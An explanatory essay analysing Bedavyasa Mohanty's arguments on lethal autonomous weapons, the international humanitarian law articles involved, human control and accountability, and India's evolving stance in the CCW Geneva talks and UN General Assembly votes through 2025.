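# Bedavyasa Mohanty on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and India's Position in the Geneva Talks

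## Who Mohanty is, and what the Geneva talks are about

Bedavyasa Mohanty, an Indian lawyer, argued in 2016 that governments cannot hold back the development of weapons that pick and attack targets on their own, but can set rules for how armed forces use them. He thought those rules should keep people in control of the weapons so that states remain responsible for how they use them. He wanted India to help write the rules while building the weapons.

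Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. They have yet to agree on a definition. They also disagree about whether international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law on how wars are fought, is enough to deal with these weapons or new rules are needed.

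### A lawyer who wrote mostly about encryption

Mohanty earned his law degree in 2015 from the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata, after interning at two internet policy research centres and India's Central Information Commission. He then joined the Cyber Initiative of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank that receives funding from Reliance Industries, according to NewsClick's *As Lethal Autonomous Weapons Loom Large, Experts Call for Human Intervention* (2017). He was a junior fellow there in 2016 and an associate fellow by late 2017. In May 2019 he was preparing to leave for graduate study at the University of Michigan Law School.

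Autonomous weapons were a secondary subject for Mohanty, whose longer publications are about encryption. In *'Going Dark' in India*, Mohanty (2016) examined how far the police should be able to read encrypted messages. For *Encryption Policy 2.0*, Mohanty (2017) drew on round tables in New Delhi and Bengaluru with officials, companies and engineers. A short biography on Lawfare, an American site on law and security, also lists surveillance law and net neutrality among his subjects. The author note that ORF printed in May 2016 lists his research subjects as cyber security and encryption; by that December, they also included autonomous weapons. He came to the subject as a technology lawyer, with no evident background in arms control or the military.

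That background may partly explain his central claim that policy is unlikely to restrain the development of autonomous weapons, although he does not compare them with encryption when he writes about them. India's attempts to control encryption gave him a close view of rules aimed at a technology itself. *The Encryption Debate in India* (Mohanty, 2019) describes how a 1999 licence barred internet providers from using keys longer than 40 bits without permission. The new 2013 licence dropped the limit without explanation. A ban on "bulk encryption" stayed in force, but nobody defined the term and officials seldom enforced the ban. In 2015 the government proposed that users keep readable copies of their encrypted messages for 90 days, then withdrew the proposal within days, partly because critics pointed out that anyone could get unregistered tools online.

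Mohanty's views on LAWS appear in two known texts. The earlier and fuller one is *Command and Ctrl*, an ORF issue brief dated 25 May 2016. In it, he discusses the problem of defining autonomous weapons, assesses them against the rules of IHL, and recommends what India should do. He wrote it a month after the third informal meeting in Geneva, and he discusses India's statement there.

The other text is a November 2017 article for The Wire, an Indian news site, which he wrote after attending the first formal session of the talks as an independent observer. It mostly reports which governments wanted a ban, which refused, and what the invited experts told the delegates. Near the end, he suggests that states should first work out what they find unacceptable about these weapons. The brief, which predates the formal talks, is therefore the main source for his argument.

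### Two definitions and a ship's gun

Mohanty quotes two definitions of autonomous weapons in the brief. The US Defense Department's definition, from its Directive 3000.09, covers any system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override, as long as they need no more human input to choose a target and fire.

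The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the law of war, presented its own definition of an autonomous weapon at the Geneva meeting of April 2016, "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". Those functions are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging, neutralising or destroying it.

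The Phalanx, one of Mohanty's examples, shows how the two definitions work. It is a gun that the US Navy has used on its surface ships since 1978 to shoot down incoming missiles. Mohanty quotes the Navy's description, which says the gun performs "its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". Once the crew switch it on, the gun finds a missile, assesses whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether the shots have destroyed it.

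That is an autonomous weapon under the Defense Department's definition, because nobody has to do anything between activation and firing. It still counts if a sailor watches the screen and can stop the gun, since the department includes supervised systems. It is also an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because the machine both selects and attacks targets.

Mohanty calls the ICRC's definition the "more expansive" of the two, but the difference doesn't affect the Phalanx in automatic operation. It could matter if the same gun were set to find and track missiles but wait for a sailor's order before firing. The American definition would then exclude it. The ICRC's general phrase about autonomy in critical functions might still include it, since the machine does most of the selecting, but the explanation that follows requires selecting *and* attacking without human intervention, and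 that stricter reading would exclude the gun too. Either way, the answer depends on how the crew have set the gun, since the hardware is the same in both modes.

Other systems in the brief fall outside both definitions, which depend on who chooses the target and who applies the force. A remote-controlled aircraft is excluded because an operator flies it and decides what it shoots at. The unmanned vessel that the Pentagon's research agency began testing at sea in 2016 could run by itself for 60 to 90 days, but it is excluded because its main job was to follow submarines, not attack them.

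Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and neither requires the target to be a person. A treaty that banned everything covered by either one would ban a naval gun from the 1970s and the German army's Mantis, a set of six 35 mm guns that detects and shoots down projectiles close to a base. Mohanty reported in The Wire that states were still divided over whether LAWS included existing weapons like these or only more sophisticated future ones, and that the governments refusing a ban were mainly those that already had weapons with some autonomy. Germany was one of them. In the brief, he proposed considering lethality before autonomy, which would largely exempt guns that shoot at missiles.

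Neil Davison of the ICRC's arms unit drew a different conclusion about the same weapons. According to NewsClick, he told an ORF conference in October 2017 that the talks could learn from missile and rocket defences because these already do some of their own targeting. He saw the transfer of targeting to machines as the distinguishing feature of LAWS, and defensive guns already involve such a transfer.

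When the Defense Department reissued its directive in January 2023, it kept the test of selecting and engaging targets. Rajpurohit (2026) cites this version in *Force Multipliers*, and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, has almost the same formula. Although this description is common, states have not agreed that it, or any other, should define what a treaty covers.

### How the CCW works

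The CCW dates from 1980. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text is a framework, and the actual prohibitions sit in protocols, which each state can accept or decline. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, lists the five:

- Protocol I: weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect
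- Protocol II: mines, booby-traps and similar devices
- Protocol III: incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV: blinding lasers
- Protocol V: explosive remnants of war

A binding agreement on LAWS inside the CCW would most naturally be a sixth protocol. States could instead settle for something weaker, such as a political declaration or non-binding principles.

Discussion began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each lasting about a week. Governments could hear from lawyers, engineers and soldiers without making any commitments. In December 2016, as Lawfare records, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). UNIDIR's *autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes its mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about emerging technologies in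 the area of LAWS, and to consider a working definition. The group can only recommend, and the treaty's member states must decide whether to open negotiations or adopt a protocol.

The name "group of governmental experts" is a little misleading, because the UN has also used it for groups on cyber operations, which UNIDIR points out work quite differently. Those were small panels with selected members, while the CCW group is open to every state in the treaty (125 in 2017), and campaigners and researchers can attend. Its first session was planned for August 2017, but the organisers postponed it to 13–17 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, chaired it. Eighty-six countries attended, according to *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025).

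Mohanty lists some of the questions that Gill's report left for the next year's session: whether an enemy could hack LAWS and take control of them, how they would change the balance of power between states, and whether the reviews that governments must already carry out on new weapons are enough to keep LAWS within the law.

The GGE decides by consensus rather than by vote, and a text passes when no delegation formally objects. A proposal with eighty supporters and one determined opponent therefore fails. The member states follow the same practice when they meet to act on the group's recommendations, which gives an opponent a second chance to block. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a country that dislikes a proposed protocol could stay out, but consensus also lets it prevent all the others from adopting that protocol within the CCW. Often it does not need to object, because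 delegations that expect an objection tend to weaken a text in advance.

The case for the consensus rule is that countries with advanced weapons programmes take part in the CCW knowing that nobody can outvote them, and an agreement that includes them is worth more than one without them. But the rule also makes the talks slow. Mohan, a UNIDIR researcher who appeared on the podcast Interpreting India, described a group still stuck on definitions, on the relation between human and machine, and on whether the rules should be voluntary or set out in a treaty. The definition was already part of the group's mandate in 2016. Arun Mohan Sukumar, who headed the ORF initiative where Mohanty worked, predicted in October 2017 that legal rules would probably come only after some "scary" event involving an autonomous weapon, though he called the GGE a "great start".

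SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes growing dissatisfaction with the CCW and pressure to move the debate to other forums. Some governments, frustrated with the pace, have turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a non-binding resolution over objections. Austria has done so with some 30 co-sponsors, including Sri Lanka.

### Three positions

States and campaigners in the debate fall roughly into three camps:

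- **Ban:** some want a treaty that prohibits LAWS before they come into general use, and by November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 22 states on this side, including Pakistan, Cuba and the Holy See.
- **Regulate:** others want new rules on how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, with prohibitions, if any, only for particular kinds.
- **Rely on existing law:** a third camp holds that IHL already applies to these weapons and that states should concentrate on complying with it.

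The boundaries between these camps are loose. At the first GGE session, Brazil said the time had come for a legal or political instrument, which would mean rules but not necessarily a ban. The United States, Germany and Russia all opposed a ban, which is compatible with either of the other two positions. The first two camps have since moved closer together through what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. De Silva de Alwis (2026) recounts in *the Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches* that the Austrian resolution took note of the UN Secretary-General's call for treaty negotiations on that basis.

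Mohanty broadly belongs with the regulators. He thought an outright ban would be difficult and perhaps "ill advised", given the military advantages of automation. He also thought that existing IHL did not cover all the problems these weapons raise, and he called for specialised international rules on their use. Most regulators could accept those views, but fewer would agree with leaving development unregulated while urging his own government to speed it up.

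## What Mohanty argues about definitions, human control and accountability

Mohanty begins his case for leaving development alone with the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons. In the ORF brief, he treats autonomy as a spectrum that runs from "automated" weapons and devices to fully autonomous weapons. People keep so much control over the automated ones, such as remote-controlled aircraft and bomb-disposal machines, that responsibility is easy to assign. Because governments keep much of the technology secret, diplomats have looked for a definition broad enough to cover whatever exists, which he thinks has been counterproductive.

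Mohanty argues that rules should cover the use of these weapons rather than the development of their technology. The machine learning in them also has civilian uses, so limits on developing or testing it would hold back useful products. Engineers also improve the technology in small steps, and it is hard to tell which steps have a military use. Rules would also take too long to write. Mohanty expected any new regime to need at least a few years of consultation, while a forecast he relied on had processing power doubling every two years for two more decades. He concludes that for rules on use, "the central point for consideration should therefore be lethality and not autonomy".

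The civilian uses are a good argument against restricting machine learning in general, but a weaker one against restricting weapons, because a treaty can define what it forbids by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons while industry still uses many of the same chemicals. The point about speed also counts against Mohanty's proposal, since rules on use need the same slow consultations. But those rules can last longer, because a ban on attacking civilians doesn't go out of date when processors improve. A month after his brief, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) recommended that India adopt domestic regulations on both development and use.

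### Lethality as the test

Mohanty's own examples don't fit the test well. He suggests that the Phalanx and Mantis guns may not deserve international attention because they mainly defend against "inanimate threats". Both could easily kill people, so lethality does not set them apart from other weapons. They differ because they target missiles and shells, which have nobody inside. If a crew set the same gun to fire at boats, its hardware and autonomy would be unchanged, but his reason for exempting it would no longer apply.

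Lethality alone is also too broad a test, because it would cover rifles, which the Geneva talks aren't trying to regulate. Mohanty narrows it to systems "capable of, and designed to evaluate" lethality, a phrase he doesn't explain. He probably means machines that decide whether to use deadly force. If so, the test again depends on autonomy, and lawmakers still have to settle how much of the decision a machine may make. The test is also too narrow, because IHL protects civilian homes and power stations as well as people. A machine that destroyed empty houses could break the law without killing anyone.

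A rule based on targets looks more workable, and a similar idea still has support. The ICRC now wants limits on using these weapons against people, according to Kuwali in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*.

Mohanty calls his approach "ends-based", meaning that a weapon's legal treatment should depend on what it does in battle, not on how it works. Arora, in *India, Autonomous Weapons, And The Effects-Based Premise Of International Humanitarian Law*, accepts a similar premise for a machine that only carries out a judgement a person has already made, but argues that it gives no guidance once the machine itself does the legal reasoning, such as working out who is a civilian. The Phalanx perhaps seems an easy case because shooting down a missile over open water takes very little legal reasoning.

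### The articles of Additional Protocol I

Mohanty starts from existing law when he discusses rules on use. He works through Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that sets out the rules on attacks and new weapons.

Article 35 forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and those likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Mohanty concludes that LAWS which work by physical force may well be lawful in themselves, if their programmers set the operating limits carefully. That seems right, since a bullet makes the same wound whoever chose the target. But he also reads Article 35 as banning weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That ban is in Article 51(4)(b), which he doesn't cite and which covers weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". An autonomous weapon with bad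 enough sensors could therefore be unlawful wherever it is used. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon unlawful, and finds no agreement among states.

Article 36 requires a state to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts and determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Mohanty mistakenly paraphrases this as a duty to check whether the study or development is itself prohibited. But the state must assess the weapon's use during development, so the law he relies on already applies to a stage he wants to leave unregulated.

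During the fighting, Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Article 51(4)(a) forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Mohanty worries that a weapon programmed to respond to apparent threats will sometimes hit civilians, and that nobody will be able to intervene once it has fired. He sees a conflict with Article 57(2)(b), which he describes as a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The article also requires this if the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

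That last ground is the rule of proportionality, which Mohanty names in his 2017 article but does not set out in the brief. An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No sensor measures military advantage, so someone has to weigh it against lives. In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the West Point military academy, Gerald Mako objects that AI relies on preset metrics where people would reason about the context. Proportionality is probably the hardest of the rules for a machine to follow, and discussing it would have helped Mohanty's case for human control.

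Mohanty also seems to misread Article 58(a), which he says requires the attacker to move civilians out of the area before engaging the enemy. The article requires each party to try, as far as feasible, to move civilians "under their control" away from military objectives, which appears to bind whichever side holds the area, normally the defender. The closest duty on the attacker is in Article 57(2)(c), which requires effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. The error makes autonomous attacks look harder to justify than they are, but his broader conclusion still holds because Article 57 places enough duties on the attacker to support it.

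Mohanty concludes that legality depends mostly on place. At sea and in the air, where he considers the civilian presence negligible, he thinks the use of LAWS "can be unrestrained". On land and in cities, where most wars happen, he thinks it may well break the law. The contrast is sound, but "unrestrained" is too strong. Article 57(4) requires reasonable precautions at sea and in the air too, and the full rules apply when ships or aircraft attack targets on land. The sea is also not always empty. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe a loitering munition, which can circle an area before it strikes, launched at a suspected hostile vessel in the Red Sea with other craft close by.

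Mohanty then concedes that once a country has developed these weapons, it may be hard to confine them to particular branches of the military or particular battlefields. He takes this as a reason for rules on the conduct of war in general. But a weapon built for the open sea may then end up in a city, so the concession is just as good a reason to set limits at the design stage, which fits poorly with his main thesis.

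### Which of these rules bind India

Mohanty also leaves out that India is not a party to the Protocol. Srinivas Burra, a law professor in New Delhi, discussed the likely reasons in The Wire in 2017. They concern the status that the 1977 protocols might give to self-determination movements and insurgents, and have nothing to do with weapons. The article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki still listed India as a non-signatory in June 2025. Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, so in a war between the two countries, the rules on attacks would come mainly from customary international law.

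Customary law binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. According to the ICRC, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom. They allow only lawful weapons and targets, forbid excessive harm to civilians, and require all feasible precautions. Most of what Mohanty draws from Articles 35, 48, 51 and 57 therefore binds India in substance anyway. Pocar adds that details which follow necessarily from a customary principle bind even a state that never accepted the treaty, which would support the view that India also has a duty to cancel an attack when the rules require it.

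India's duty to review new weapons is less certain. Eqbal (2017), in *Revisiting India's Non-Ratification of the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions*, argues that India consented to Articles 35, 36 and 48 because it took part in the conference that adopted them by consensus. But a state can agree to a draft without accepting a duty, and lawyers dispute whether Article 36 has become custom. India would still have a practical reason to review its weapons, because it can hardly obey the other rules without knowing what those weapons will do. The United States, which hasn't ratified the Protocol either, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

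### An illustration: a bus stops beside the target

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a munition at an enemy ammunition truck parked on a country road. The flight takes eight minutes. The road is otherwise empty at launch, but in the fifth minute a bus with thirty passengers pulls up beside the truck.

The truck is still a military objective, so the ground Mohanty cites for cancelling the attack does not apply. The rule of proportionality still requires the army to cancel or suspend the attack once the danger to thirty civilians is apparent, because destroying one truck would be unlikely to justify killing them.

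If the munition has a camera and a working abort link, the operator sees the bus, has three minutes to abort the attack, and breaks the rule by doing nothing. But an operator supervising forty munitions at once may never notice the bus. In that case the link does not protect the passengers, and the fault may lie with whoever planned the workload.

If the munition has no link, or the enemy has jammed it, nobody can cancel the attack. That alone doesn't make the munition unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell usually lands much sooner, and the scene has more time to change in eight minutes, so more depends on the decision to launch. Under Article 57(2)(a), those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and hold back if the expected harm is excessive. Here they would have to consider how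 much traffic the road usually carries and whether they had a weapon they could recall. Engineers could instead program the munition to turn away when it detects people, but that would leave the judgement to software.

Limits on time and area help in a different way. Suppose the army fires from closer, so that the flight takes two minutes, and the munition disarms itself if it hasn't struck by then or if the truck has moved more than 100 metres. The attack is then over before the bus arrives in the fifth minute. The limits shorten the period over which the commander's judgement has to remain correct, but they cannot replace the power to cancel, because a bus that arrived in the first minute would still be in danger. Kuwali reports that the ICRC and SIPRI recommend combining such limits on the weapon with restrictions on where forces use it and requirements for how people supervise it.

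### What counts as human control

Mohanty wanted international rules to guarantee meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep enough control over a weapon to make and answer for decisions to use force. In 2016 he asked states to negotiate a "comprehensive and future-proof definition" of it, but did not offer one himself. The request was odd because he thought attempts to define the weapons had been counterproductive, though a list of what people must be able to do may go out of date more slowly than a description of a technology. In a paper for another ORF brief that December, England (2016), who headed the ICRC's regional delegation in New Delhi, also wanted the debate to settle the type and degree of human control.

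In a November 2017 report from Geneva for The Wire, Mohanty wrote that the discussion had arrived at a bare minimum, that people must keep "operational control", such as the power to cancel an attack if they realise it may endanger civilians. He was summarising the debate and cited no text that states had adopted. Taken strictly, that minimum would rule out a munition without an abort link, even one with tight limits on time and area. He also noted that many countries supported "meaningful" control but few had explained what that involved.

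Mohanty reports that the United States offered a different phrase, "appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force", from the same Pentagon directive that supplied one of his definitions. Control suggests continuing influence over the machine, whereas a commander can finish exercising judgement before launch. According to an article in War on the Rocks, people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before the weapon is deployed, and the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, read the same policy as requiring that operators be able to intervene and override when necessary. The two readings could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the policy allows a munition with no communications link to its operator. The first reading fits the directive's definition better, because the definition covers weapons that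 need no human input after activation.

The United States argues that no single threshold suits every weapon. In Mako and Al-Thani's example, a gun defending against drones may need less live supervision than a loitering munition over a city. Mohanty's contrast between sea and city rests on similar reasoning. Under this approach, however, other states can hardly check whether a level of judgement was "appropriate". At the Geneva session of March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, though their wording varied. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

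In practice, either standard can be met in name only. Bo cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza to mark people as targets. According to one of the magazine's sources, staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender falls outside both definitions Mohanty quotes, because a person approves each strike. It would also fall outside the working description the GGE has used, which SIPRI notes does not cover systems that only support decisions.

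At the end of his brief, Mohanty reports a view that machines may not soon replace people in the final step of an attack, because keeping a person there loses little time. If so, he thought, the legal complexity would be "significantly reduced". The accounts from Gaza suggest that it would not be. People made the final decision and could have refused, but the machine had already selected the people they were considering. The power to cancel an attack is of little use to someone who lacks the time and information to judge it.

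### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Mohanty wants human control to ensure "a certain degree of responsibility over state actors". He does not say whether the operator, commander, programmer or manufacturer should answer for an unlawful attack, what degree of fault would be enough, or which court would decide.

Mohanty could have drawn on a much fuller argument, which Docherty made for Human Rights Watch in April 2016 in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. She accepted that someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is guilty of it. The harder case is a weapon that does something unlawful and unexpected. Nobody can punish the machine, and no person decided to attack. Commanders answer for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, but they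 couldn't have foreseen an unpredictable act by a weapon. Lawsuits would seldom help either, because American defence contractors generally have immunity and few victims can afford to sue abroad. Docherty concluded that states should ban the weapons to avoid this "accountability gap".

Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar whom Bo is answering, argues that the gap already exists, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. In his view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Bo accepts that there is a gap today but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and because people and machines contribute to each other's errors. No court had yet tried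 a war crime committed with such a system. Bo notes that in aviation, responsibility has sometimes stayed with the pilot after automation had taken over much of the control, so the law may also blame the wrong person.

Command responsibility may cover more than Docherty allowed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, which made a commander answerable for atrocities he had failed to prevent. Mako argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable targeting defects could be liable on similar grounds. Yet in the same article he objects that the doctrine assumes effective control over human subordinates. Even if courts extended it to machines, it would cover only defects the commander should have known about. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age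 Warfare* (2026), from a US defence study centre in Hawaii, attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That explanation is persuasive for poor testing or impossible workloads, but less so for a fault that careful testing would have missed.

The law of state responsibility leaves a smaller gap. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), AI does not change these two conditions, though it can make attribution harder. Magdalena Pacholska, in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), goes further, finding that military AI raises no unique issues in this area of law. Her view is convincing where a state's own forces launched the weapon, because the launch is the state's act whatever the software then does. Mohanty's hope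 that human control would secure state responsibility is therefore somewhat misplaced. States are largely responsible already, and control matters more for holding individuals to account, which he doesn't discuss. SIPRI (2022) treats the two kinds of responsibility as complementary.

Some cases would still fall outside both. Suppose the munition in the illustration was properly tested and carefully launched, but a hidden software defect made it mistake the bus for the truck. The operator and the commander would probably have committed no crime. If the army had taken every feasible precaution, the state might not have broken the law either. Detailed records of design, testing and launch, which Mako and Kuwali both recommend, would help investigators find out whether the defect was undetectable. But the passengers' families could count on compensation only under a rule that made states pay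 regardless of fault, and Mohanty does not propose one.

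## What India has said and done in the talks

India's earliest known position on LAWS was more sceptical than its later ones. In his 2016 brief, Mohanty reports that Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Verma warned an informal meeting in Geneva that LAWS could widen the technology gap between states, and cautioned against presuming that they would reduce casualties.

Mohanty dates Verma's speech to April 2016, but the file he cites is labelled 2015. States met informally in April of both years. Verma more likely spoke in 2015, because a 2016 speech would not have a 2015 label unless someone had made a clerical error. If so, Mohanty was commenting on a position that was already a year old.

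### Gill's chairmanship

In December 2016 the CCW states chose India to chair their new GGE, and Gill, India's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, took the post. Sukumar of ORF wrote in The Wire that India was chosen because it was a party to the CCW with a predictable line on disarmament and export controls, and because Gill was a veteran negotiator who had recently run the foreign ministry's disarmament division. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can spoil such appointments, did not oppose the choice.

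Sukumar also expected chairing the group to be awkward for India, which would have to balance the other members' conflicting positions while advancing its own interests. He saw little discussion of AI in warfare within the Indian government. He recalled that India had given in to outside pressure before, as in 2002, when it joined a US-led effort to remove the head of the chemical weapons watchdog.

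As chair, Gill's job was to run the meetings, draft the report and look for wording that no delegation would reject. India's delegation spoke separately for the government, so his remarks as chair are not evidence of India's position. He set out his own approach in *The AI battlefield* (2017), which The Hindu published on the day the first session opened. He proposed "distributed technology governance", in which IHL, national regulation and industry self-regulation would each be developed with the other two in mind. He did not say whether states should ban the weapons.

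In his report on that session for The Wire, Mohanty describes invited experts who were more alarmed than many of the governments. Many of the AI specialists seemed to think the danger from uncontrollable weapons far outweighed any civilian lives that better targeting might save. One called LAWS the next weapons of mass destruction, because a single operator could launch so many of them. At a side event, campaigners showed a film by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, in which tiny drones carrying explosives wreak havoc. Other scientists called the film sensationalist. Russia warned against alarmist approaches that were "cerebral and detached from reality".

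India advised balancing the lethality of the weapons against military necessity, which Mohanty described as a "wait-and-watch approach". The label seems fair, since in his account India did not join the states calling for a ban, call a ban premature as Germany did, or offer a proposal of its own.

### Ten principles in 2018, an eleventh in 2019

Gill chaired two more sessions, in April and August 2018. In its August report, the group listed the stages at which people can exercise control over a weapon, from research and testing to use and the power to abort. It also agreed ten non-binding guiding principles, which in short form are:

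- IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- States must review the legality of new weapons, in terms close to those of Article 36.
- They should consider physical security, cyber safeguards and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
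- They should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment.
- They should consider how the technology could help armed forces comply with IHL.
- They should not describe the machines as if they were human.
- They should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
- The CCW is an appropriate forum, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

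In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group added a principle that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law, and that this interaction may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. The CCW's member states endorsed all eleven principles that November. The Carnegie Endowment's article on India's approach to LAWS therefore gives India's chairmanship a little too much credit for leading the group to all eleven.

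Every delegation could accept the principles partly because they leave open how much control people must keep and when they must have it. India also accepted the principles on weapons reviews and risk assessment. These apply during development, so they go further than Mohanty wanted.

### From a political declaration to a working paper

By 2023 India had moved from waiting to supporting a political declaration based on the guiding principles, as Ray (2023) said in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*. The declaration would commit governments publicly without binding them in law. Ray wanted the group to prioritise working out what characterises these weapons. He also argued that "catch-all" condemnation of the technologies would be counterproductive, since several had transformed India's development.

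By 4 March 2024, a year later, armed forces were using weapons with autonomous features on what seemed an unprecedented scale. Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, took this as a reason to keep the talks in the CCW and to connect any prohibition to "military reality". Campaigners instead conclude from the same wars that states need binding rules quickly. Ray said India favoured legally binding arms control in principle, but that much more work was needed before meaningful negotiations could begin. He did not say how much, and since states had been arguing about definitions for a decade, that condition could postpone a treaty indefinitely.

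India set out its position in a working paper dated 16 May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In a version of the two-tier approach, India would prohibit the use of fully autonomous LAWS "which cannot be used in compliance with IHL" and regulate the use of all others. Each state would apply the rules through its own national policies. Safeguards such as automatic deactivation, testing standards and training for commanders would be voluntary.

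The scope of these rules depends on three terms. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. For India, full autonomy broadly means that the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target with the human out of the loop. India would exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop, and would regulate only LAWS designed for use against people. The Phalanx naval gun would be exempt on both grounds when a sailor supervises it, because it is already in use and is not designed for use against people.

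India would also exclude "uncrewed vehicles" but does not explain why. Read literally, the exclusion would cover many of the weapons that worry other governments, including an armed drone that chose its own human targets, which would be one of the clearest cases of a LAWS. India may have meant only remotely controlled vehicles, but the paper does not include that limit.

The proposed prohibition adds little to existing law, because a weapon that no army can use lawfully is already unlawful. It would add more if states agreed on which weapons those are, but India has not named any.

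Much of the paper resembles Mohanty's argument. India wants regulations limited to "the use and effects of the system" and treats lethality as essential to their scope. But it defines lethality as the product of both design and use. This raises again a difficulty in Mohanty's approach, because regulators who must consider design cannot look only at how soldiers use the weapon.

Mohanty hoped that human control would keep states responsible, but India places ultimate responsibility on the "human operator/user" and asks the GGE not to prejudge the law of state responsibility. An operator supervising forty munitions could therefore be held responsible for a workload that superiors had set.

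### Three votes in New York

The Government of India's *Statement by India at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2024) notes that India is a party to the CCW and all five of its protocols. India's record on landmines helps explain why it prefers this forum. It abstains on the yearly UN resolution supporting the anti-personnel mine ban treaty, which other states negotiated outside the CCW. It points instead to the CCW's protocol on mines, which takes account of the defence needs of states with long borders. Inside the CCW, India can also block a text it cannot accept.

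Austria first brought its resolution on LAWS to the UN General Assembly in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that India voted against it on 1 November in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that India wanted to keep the subject in the GGE, which already had the military and legal expertise, a body of agreed work and the support of the major military powers.

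Russia objected that the resolution would undermine the GGE, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). But the United States also rejected a parallel process and still voted in favour, so preferring the GGE did not require a vote against the resolution.

India abstained in November 2024. The Government of India's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024) argued that parallel mandates duplicated effort and resources. In separate votes on individual paragraphs, India opposed one that it thought broadened the subject with "contentious concepts" and another because it considered human rights law and international criminal law outside the committee's remit. China, Israel and Ukraine were among the other states that abstained when the full Assembly voted that December, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*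 (2024).

India voted in favour of the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Government of India, 2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) reports that states used the resolution to call on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. That wording supported the forum India wanted, so India changed its vote partly because the text had changed.

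India still abstained on the paragraph about human rights law, again because of the committee's remit. But it also objects on substance. In *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), which covers a resolution on military AI from the same month, India wrote that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

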